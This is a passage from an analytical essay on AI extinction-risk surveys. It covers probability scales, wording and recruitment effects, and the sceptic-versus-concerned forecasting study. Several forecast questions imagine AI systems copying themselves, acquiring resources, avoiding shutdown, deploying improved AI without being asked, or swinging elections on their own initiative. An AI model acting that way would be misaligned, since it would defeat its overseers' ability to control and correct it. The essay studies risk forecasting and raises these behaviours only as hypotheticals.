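Very small answers above zero also need some caution. Karger tells Rodriguez that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, and that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. A superforecaster who answers one in a billion may have no firm reason to prefer it to one in a million, yet on a logarithmic chart that difference is about as wide as the one between 0.1% and 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation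 between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so short-run accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the extremes.

### Matching the scale to the question

Percentages are the right scale for expected harm. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the probability of extinction from 3% to 2% prevents 80 million expected deaths, while lowering it from 0.38% to zero prevents about 30 million. In log odds, the first change is 0.18 units and the second is infinite, so a government that used log odds to decide where to spend money would favor the second change even though it prevents fewer expected deaths.

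Log odds are the right scale for the strength of evidence, because evidence adds to them:

new log odds = old log odds + log₁₀( *k* )

Here *k* is how many times likelier the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose two experts see a result and both put *k* at 10. The first expert's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and the second's from 50% to about 91%. The second estimate rises far more in percentage points, but both move by one unit on a base-10 log-odds scale, because the experts agree on how strong the evidence is.

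In the institute's later study of 11 sceptical and 11 worried participants, the sceptics put the risk at about 0.1%. Karger says they would raise this to about 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They would be treating the finding as strong evidence, since it would multiply their odds by about ten, but the change would barely show on a percentage chart.

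By the same reasoning, evidence with a *k* of about 8 would move the tournament's median superforecaster from 0.38% to the median AI expert's 3%. Moving an AI expert from 0.1% to 90% would take a *k* of about 9,000. By this measure, AI experts disagree with one another far more than their median differs from the superforecasters'.

The best scale for judging the two-camp claim depends on the question being asked. A gap in percentages matters more for whether experts see different amounts of harm at stake, while a gap in log odds matters more for whether they read the evidence very differently. The scale also affects pooled estimates, because averaging percentages gives the highest answers more influence than averaging log odds does. Researchers testing for two peaks should choose the scale before they see the data, or publish the result on both.

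Some results don't depend on the scale. The share of people who answered between two fixed probabilities stays the same under any conversion that keeps the answers in order, so an empty range stays empty. In the worked example with two peaks in percentages, 35% of the experts answered between 1% and 50%, more than in either supposed camp. If the tournament's AI experts were spread evenly from 0.1% to 100% on the logarithmic scale, 57% would fall between 1% and 50%. The two-camp claim is that few people fall in between, so counting those people tests it more directly than counting peaks, provided that researchers fix the two cut-off points in advance.

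## How wording and recruitment change the picture

Counting the experts who give middling answers is useful only if those answers reflect what they believe. Someone with a settled view should give roughly the same answer when the wording of a question changes slightly. A fair sample should also include people who dislike the question. Surveys about AI risk fall short on both counts, though the errors don't all bias the results in the same direction.

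### Small changes in a question

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording in AI Impacts' 2023 survey by randomly assigning three extinction questions that differ only in the cause or the deadline. Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

The table compares the other versions with the plainest one, in which "future AI advances" cause the disaster and there is no deadline. The mean answer to that version was 16.2%.

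| Change in wording | What the answers should do | What the mean did |
|---|---|---|
| The cause becomes "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Stay the same or fall | Rose to 19.4% |
| The disaster has to happen "within the next 100 years" | Stay the same or fall | Fell to 14.4% |
| The outcome is anything "extremely bad", assuming that machines can already outdo people at every task | Stay the same or rise | Fell to 9% |

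AI advances could cause extinction without people losing control of AI, for example if terrorists used an obedient AI to kill everyone. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet respondents' estimates for it had a higher mean and twice the median. Chance alone would produce a gap in means that large less than one time in a hundred, and the smaller 2022 survey found the same pattern. People often find an event more believable when they are told how it would happen. Some respondents may also have read the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction would be if people did lose control.

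The "extremely bad" question produced the lowest mean, although it covers more outcomes and assumes that the technology exists. This is probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so every point they gave to disaster had to come from another outcome. Many of the same people gave a higher number when asked about disaster alone.

Differences in wording among the four questions could move about one researcher in seven above or below the 10% mark. That is a large effect for a survey, but too small to split a continuous range of views into two camps.

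Answers about dates depend more on wording. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues also found that people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away, while people who gave the chance for fixed years put it 34 years away.

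### Percentages and odds

The largest known wording effect comes from members of the public. The team behind the 2022 forecasting tournament recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. They answered in percentages. The team then went back to the same people with eight or ten examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Ezra Karger gives the medians in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris:

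| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as odds, after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

(Some accounts of the experiment pair the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which mixes up the two questions.)

The team changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" both times and taken the number from the list.

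Percentages can cause the opposite problem, because people who think in whole numbers have no option below 1% except zero. Karger recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was more like 15%. Someone who heard only the number would probably have thought she was a pessimist.

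As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the estimates a great deal.

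Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0% or 1%. It would also be odd for so many researchers to answer 10% or more if hardly anyone meant 5%. This is a good defence of the median, but Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent.

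If AI Impacts had asked those researchers for odds and given examples, their answers might have ranged over several orders of magnitude, and a chart in log odds could have shown a separate group of sceptics. It would be hard to know whether asking for percentages had hidden that group or the examples had created it.

People can also change their answers to the same question. The tournament's AI experts began with a median estimate of a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and finished, in the same year, with 3%. Karger is wary of attributing the drop to persuasion, since the news at the time may have reassured people. Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes "the experts' estimate" has to choose between the two figures.

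### One expert, five definitions

Definitions of catastrophe differ even more than the wording of the extinction questions. Suppose an expert holds the following beliefs about what AI will cause by 2100, with thresholds close to those that real studies use.

| What AI causes | Study with a similar threshold | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP | 90% |
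| More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | The Delphi study of risk specialists | 60% |
| The death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | The 2022 tournament's "catastrophe" | 6% |
| Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI Impacts | 4% |
| Human extinction | The 2022 tournament's "extinction" | 1% |

Her two answers are consistent, but a journalist can present her as a doomer by quoting the 60% or as a sceptic by quoting the 1%. If a hundred experts had exactly her beliefs, fifty might answer the Delphi question and the other fifty the extinction question. A chart of all their answers labelled "probability of AI catastrophe" would then show one spike at 60%, another at 1% and nothing in between, even though the experts all agreed.

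Mixing definitions can also hide disagreement. If one person puts the chance of a million deaths at 20% and another puts the chance of extinction at 20%, they will appear to agree, though the second is far more worried.

In the tournament, the same people answered both questions, and the relative gap between experts and superforecasters depended on the threshold. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times theirs for extinction, so the groups look closer if a reader sees only the catastrophe figures.

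Even within one study, "catastrophic" can mean different things to different people. Saeri and colleagues first set their financial threshold for the Delphi panel at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" that a loss of $50 billion would fall into. The top level also includes a permanent slide into authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two panelists who both answer 15% could therefore have very different outcomes in mind, such as an expensive cyberattack and the end of democracy.

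AI Impacts' definition causes a different problem because it combines extinction with disempowerment. People could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying, so a researcher who expects humanity to end up comfortable but powerless should give AI Impacts a high probability and the tournament a low one. Grace says it isn't clear how much of her respondents' probability was for literal extinction. Some mentioned other outcomes in written comments.

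### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misread a result from LEAP, its expert panel. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of the panel as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

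Readers pointed out that this was a prediction about a vote. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure she will win the election, and nobody can work out the second number from the first alone. Similarly, one LEAP member might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another might see a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second means a 23% chance of progress that the whole panel would recognise as rapid.

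The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This figure is informative, but it mixes what panelists expect AI to do with how much they expect other panelists to agree, so it can't show how many experts expect rapid progress.

### Who replies

Surveys also depend on who agrees to take part.

| Survey | People invited | Share who replied |
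|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 15% |
| University College London, 2024 | People who had posted AI papers online | 4% |
| Field | Mostly authors at NeurIPS | 10% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | AI risk specialists contacted directly or through colleagues | 20% |

The Delphi response rate covers only the 826 invitations, which produced 163 participants. The other 109 panelists came through a public self-nomination form or the organisers' professional networks, so nobody can calculate a response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more worried than other experts. They also looked for people with knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harm from AI, and people who think those harms are mostly imaginary are less likely to have worked on them.

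A low response rate doesn't make a survey wrong by itself. The error in the mean is

error = share who didn't reply × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

If the people who reply put the risk four percentage points higher than those who don't, a 15% response rate gives an error of 3.4 points and a 4% response rate gives one of 3.8. So AI Impacts' higher response rate does little to reduce the error, which depends much more on whether people's views affect their decision to reply.

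Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects in particular to questions that ask people to assume that somebody will build machines able to outperform humans at every task. He thinks almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion, and would rather see research that assesses each risk carefully.

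Dietterich's concern about the assumption is reasonable. Someone who sees a 20% chance that anybody will build such machines, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 2%. A headline that reports the 10% without the condition makes that person's estimate look five times as high. But the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated AI Impacts' results, since the question that includes it produced the lowest mean of the four.

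The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those who are keen to be heard. She also criticises AI Impacts for not recruiting from the main AI ethics conferences.

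Grace replies that few people could have stayed away because of the extinction questions, since the invitation was vague and didn't mention them. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the last mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. People enthusiastic about AI safety could have been more eager to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

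Grace and colleagues also found that most demographic groups replied at similar rates, with exceptions that skewed the results in opposite directions. Women were about a third less likely to reply than average and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia, who gave higher extinction estimates, were also less likely to reply.

That leaves people like Dietterich, who knew what the survey asked and refused. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people who decline because of their opinions might make up a tenth of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. If all such people would have answered 0% to the "extremely bad" question, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the median would stay at 5% until refusers made up about one in six non-respondents. In Grace's poll, two of the twelve people gave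 such reasons, which is also one in six. Twelve people are far too few to establish the real proportion, but the median is less secure than the size of the survey suggests.

The overall shape of the distribution is more certain. Even if one in every six non-respondents were a refuser, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would fall only from 38% to about 33%. The chart would have a taller peak at the low end and a slightly thinner tail, but no new gap between them.

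The tournament asked for months of work, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to figures quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect the circles the organisers recruited from.

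### Sceptics who won't give a number

Some sceptics object to putting a probability on the risk at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too uncertain, and rest on too little evidence, to guide policy. People who worry about AI seem more willing to state a p(doom). Several surveys have targeted AI safety specialists, but no comparable survey of sceptics seems to exist.

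If sceptics stay silent, the low end of a chart will contain too few people and the average will be too high. Filling in their answers for them creates new problems. Yann LeCun has declined to give an exact figure, saying only that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Lists of p(doom) values commonly enter him as "below 0.01%", while the asteroid comparison suggests something below one in a million. Both can be true, but if the upper limits are plotted as his estimates, they will be two units apart in base-ten log odds.

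Counting every refusal to estimate the risk as a zero would be misleading. Some people refuse because they think the danger is negligible, and others because they think nobody can know how large it is, some of whom may well favour strict precautions. A survey could separate the two groups by offering "too small to be worth estimating" and "no meaningful estimate is possible" as answers, and reporting how many people chose each.

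Even sceptics who do answer can be left out of an average if the analyst drops forecasts of zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the tournament, excludes zeros from its averages on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. Most of the zeros came from superforecasters.

### An audience that chose to come

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is an extreme example of self-selection. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

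The audience's mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before Soares spoke and 56.9% after an hour of talk and discussion. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, their mean was 16.2%. The initial gap between the audience and the researchers was more than five times as large as the rise in the audience's mean.

Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main reasons for optimism. They also offered seven ranges instead of a blank box, and labelled the 20–40% range "possible but unlikely". Someone who thought disaster unlikely might have chosen that range for its label, and the analysis would then have counted the answer as 30%. AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

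Another question allows a cleaner comparison because other surveys had used exactly the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, as did only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, but much of the difference between 40% and 93% at the same university is probably due to who chooses to attend a talk predicting that everyone will die.

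Before the talk, only 17% of the audience were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimates. How much they already knew about the arguments made no clear difference to those estimates, so the ten self-described experts started out about as worried as everyone else.

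## How much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI progress

Someone who expects AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 has more reason to worry than someone who expects it in 2130. If experts disagreed only about the pace of progress, those who expected the same pace would also agree about the danger, and the dispute would end once the actual pace became clear. Researchers can test this by asking experts to assume the same pace and then estimate the risk.

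### The same experts at two speeds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its expert panel, to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The survey, LEAP's ninth wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Members gave estimates for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

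| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said that pace matters because fast progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

To see how much disagreement this could produce, take two people who accept both figures for 2100 and differ only in the probability *r* they give to rapid progress. Leaving out LEAP's moderate scenario, each person's overall risk is

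risk = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2%

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance arrives at a risk estimate of 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance arrives at 9.2%. They have nearly opposite views about the next few years of AI, but their risk estimates differ only by a factor of about three. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates would differ by a factor of five.

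The calculation may understate the effect of pace, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two experts who both expect slow progress until then may disagree about whether superintelligence arrives in 2035 or never. The institute's summary gives medians without quartiles, so it doesn't show how far apart experts remain when they all assume the same pace. An earlier study by the institute does show this, but for a small and unusual group.

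### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why experts and superforecasters were still far apart at the end of the 2022 tournament. From that tournament they recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited eleven "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, whom they expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

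Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met by video in pairs, with one person from each side. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

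| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic doubled an estimate simply because most other people's were higher.

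Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people from both ends of the range of opinion, so the gap between the two groups can't show that experts in general form two camps. Even with this recruitment, four of the 22 participants gave final estimates between 1% and 10%, and the most worried sceptic was only 0.4 percentage points below the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics' estimates differed by a factor of 20,000. People in the same group also disagreed about which events would change their minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that they were measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not two.

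The study is better evidence about why people disagree. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. Severin Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments for worrying, but that can't explain the views of these eleven sceptics, who had spent weeks on those arguments.

### Fast progress barely moves the sceptics

The team and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of existential catastrophe if it was. The team then worked out the risk if the answer was no, since the numbers have to fit together:

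risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. If *p* is the person's risk estimate now and *q* is their estimate after hearing the answer, the amount learned is

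*q* × log( *q* / *p* ) + (1 − *q*) × log( (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*) )

The score is this amount averaged over the two answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. The team compared it with the score of a perfect question, one that would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens. If someone puts the risk at 20%, sees a 35% chance of a yes, and would move to 28% on a yes or 15.7% on a no, the question scores about 2% as high as the perfect one. That was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

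Several questions were about the pace of progress. For each one, the table gives the groups' median estimates of the chance that the event happens and of the risk of existential catastrophe if it does.

| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Ratio of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% | 208 |
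| AI, unasked, writes and deploys AI software that is better at writing AI software, by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% | 143 |
| AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions by 2030 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.20% | 125 |
| The computing power needed to match the best AI results in a major field falls a hundredfold in one month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% | 107 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% | 52 |

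Even if AI starts improving AI by 2030, the concerned group's estimate is still more than a hundred times the sceptics'. The ratios in the last column would be close to 1 if the two groups disagreed only about pace.

The two groups disagree greatly about pace, as their answers to the question about economic growth show. Everyone in the concerned group gave such growth at least a 15% chance, while no sceptic gave it more than 11.2%. If the median sceptic adopted the concerned group's 43% but kept the sceptics' view of how dangerous such a world would be, their risk estimate would be about 0.27% (0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.1%). That is more than double the original figure, but the concerned group's median would still be over 70 times as high.

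Ten participants thought explosive growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. The eight included six of the eleven concerned participants. They took such growth as a sign that very powerful AI had turned out to be controllable, because an economy can hardly boom for a whole year unless people survive that year.

Evidence of danger would move the sceptics more than evidence of ability. If AI swung a democratic election on its own initiative by 2030, their median estimate would rise to 1% and the concerned group's would be 20%. The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics gave this a 1% chance and the concerned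 group 25%.

Even knowing the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. One such pair started 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to end up 21.5 points apart. Most of that narrowing comes from the possibility that testers find nothing, which would slightly reassure the concerned participant.

These conditional forecasts are rough, because participants spent about ten minutes on most of them. On the METR question they made two forecasts, and the sceptics' median risk given a yes answer was 0.25% after ten minutes and 1% after an hour. The ratios in the table might also have shrunk if people had thought for longer.

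### Closer together over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen next. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that businesses adopt new technology slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. So the groups' disagreement about pace is mainly about how quickly capable AI would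 gain power.

The team also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

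The forecasts in the table differ in both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so they do not show that the two groups agree about the danger and differ only about its date. The effect of each change depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap shrinks mostly because of the broader list, which cuts it from about 170-fold to less than fivefold with the deadline still at 2100. The longer period then cuts it to 1.3-fold. In percentage points, the broader list widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrows it to 10. Many participants also stressed how little anyone can know about events so far ahead.

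### What divides people who agree about pace

The two groups disagreed most about the chance that AI would kill everyone on purpose. The concerned group put it at 12% by 2100, about 800 times the sceptics' figure. Their estimate for extinction caused by people deliberately misusing AI was only 18 times the sceptics'. The groups therefore differ most over whether advanced AI would have goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, which is partly a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

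The concerned group's risk estimate depends more on alignment than the sceptics' does. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 researchers would have a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted. With such a solution, the concerned group's median risk would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%, because most sceptics did not think the problem was likely to be fatal. Some expected AI to absorb human values from human data. Others argued that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing everybody.

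The groups also disagreed about how people would behave. Sceptics thought early accidents would frighten governments and companies into acting, while the concerned group expected competition to make developers careless. One concerned participant cut an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI development seem more likely. The same disagreement appeared in LEAP's ninth wave, where some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

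Some of the gap comes from the difficulty of killing everyone. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Their ratio of 32 is still large, but much smaller than 170.

The two groups also placed the burden of proof differently. Sceptics tended to say that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to say that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, and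 neither depends on when powerful AI arrives.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would soon wipe out humanity, which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would keep living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

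Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it wouldn't change their estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference, since if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too.

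Even so, many of the sceptics didn't think the danger was negligible. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

### Is evidence closing the gap?

One of the 2023 questions already seems to have an answer. It asked participants to forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in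 maths*), and the 2023 question covered all of those that were still unsolved.

The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so on this question the sceptics expected faster progress. Neither group expected it to change their estimates of the risk much. If it happened, the concerned group's median estimate would be 20%, slightly lower than if it didn't, and the sceptics' would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. If they update as they said they would, this major achievement in AI will leave the two groups about as far apart as before.

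The question didn't distinguish between a proof in 2026 and a less surprising one in 2029. Williams asks whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Participants also may not update as they said they would, because they were poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then cut those estimates because policymakers had started paying attention.

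On average, experts and superforecasters both expect AI to have a larger impact than they did in 2025, and their views have moved closer together. In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. They answered again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The difference between the groups halved, although about three quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

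The two groups also give similar dates for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI was eight times the median superforecaster's. If a gap that large remains, such similar timelines can't explain it.

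So far, the most common error about the pace of AI progress has been to underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology and underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

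A more recent forecast may turn out too low as well. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, in hours of skilled human work. The record was an hour and a half when LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

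It might seem to follow that the more worried experts have won the argument, since AI has moved faster than most forecasters expected. But a forecast of extinction has another part:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI)

Questions about benchmarks and medals mostly test how likely powerful AI is by 2100, and the two groups in the 2023 study already agreed on that. Assuming that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's final estimate by its probability of powerful AI by 2100 gives the probability of catastrophe if powerful AI is developed. This is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. If both groups became certain that powerful AI was coming by 2100, their estimates would rise to those figures, and the concerned group's estimate would still be about 170 times the sceptics'.

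Nobody can score forecasts of the second factor directly, because there is no record of powerful AIs that did or didn't destroy their makers. Skill at forecasting the first factor may not carry over to the second, since the tournament forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Tests of how AI systems behave when they could deceive people or resist shutdown are more relevant to the dispute, and both groups said in 2023 that the results would affect their estimates.

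## What submissions to governments and open letters show

Experts can agree about how dangerous AI is and still want different laws. In Severin Field's survey, people who took AI risk less seriously tended to want AGI sooner, so views on risk and policy are related. But a person's p(doom) is a poor guide to which government measures they will support, such as compulsory testing, incident reporting, liability for harm, licences or a pause.

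One reason is that the case for a measure depends on how far it would lower the risk:

expected benefit = size of the harm × (risk without the measure − risk with it)

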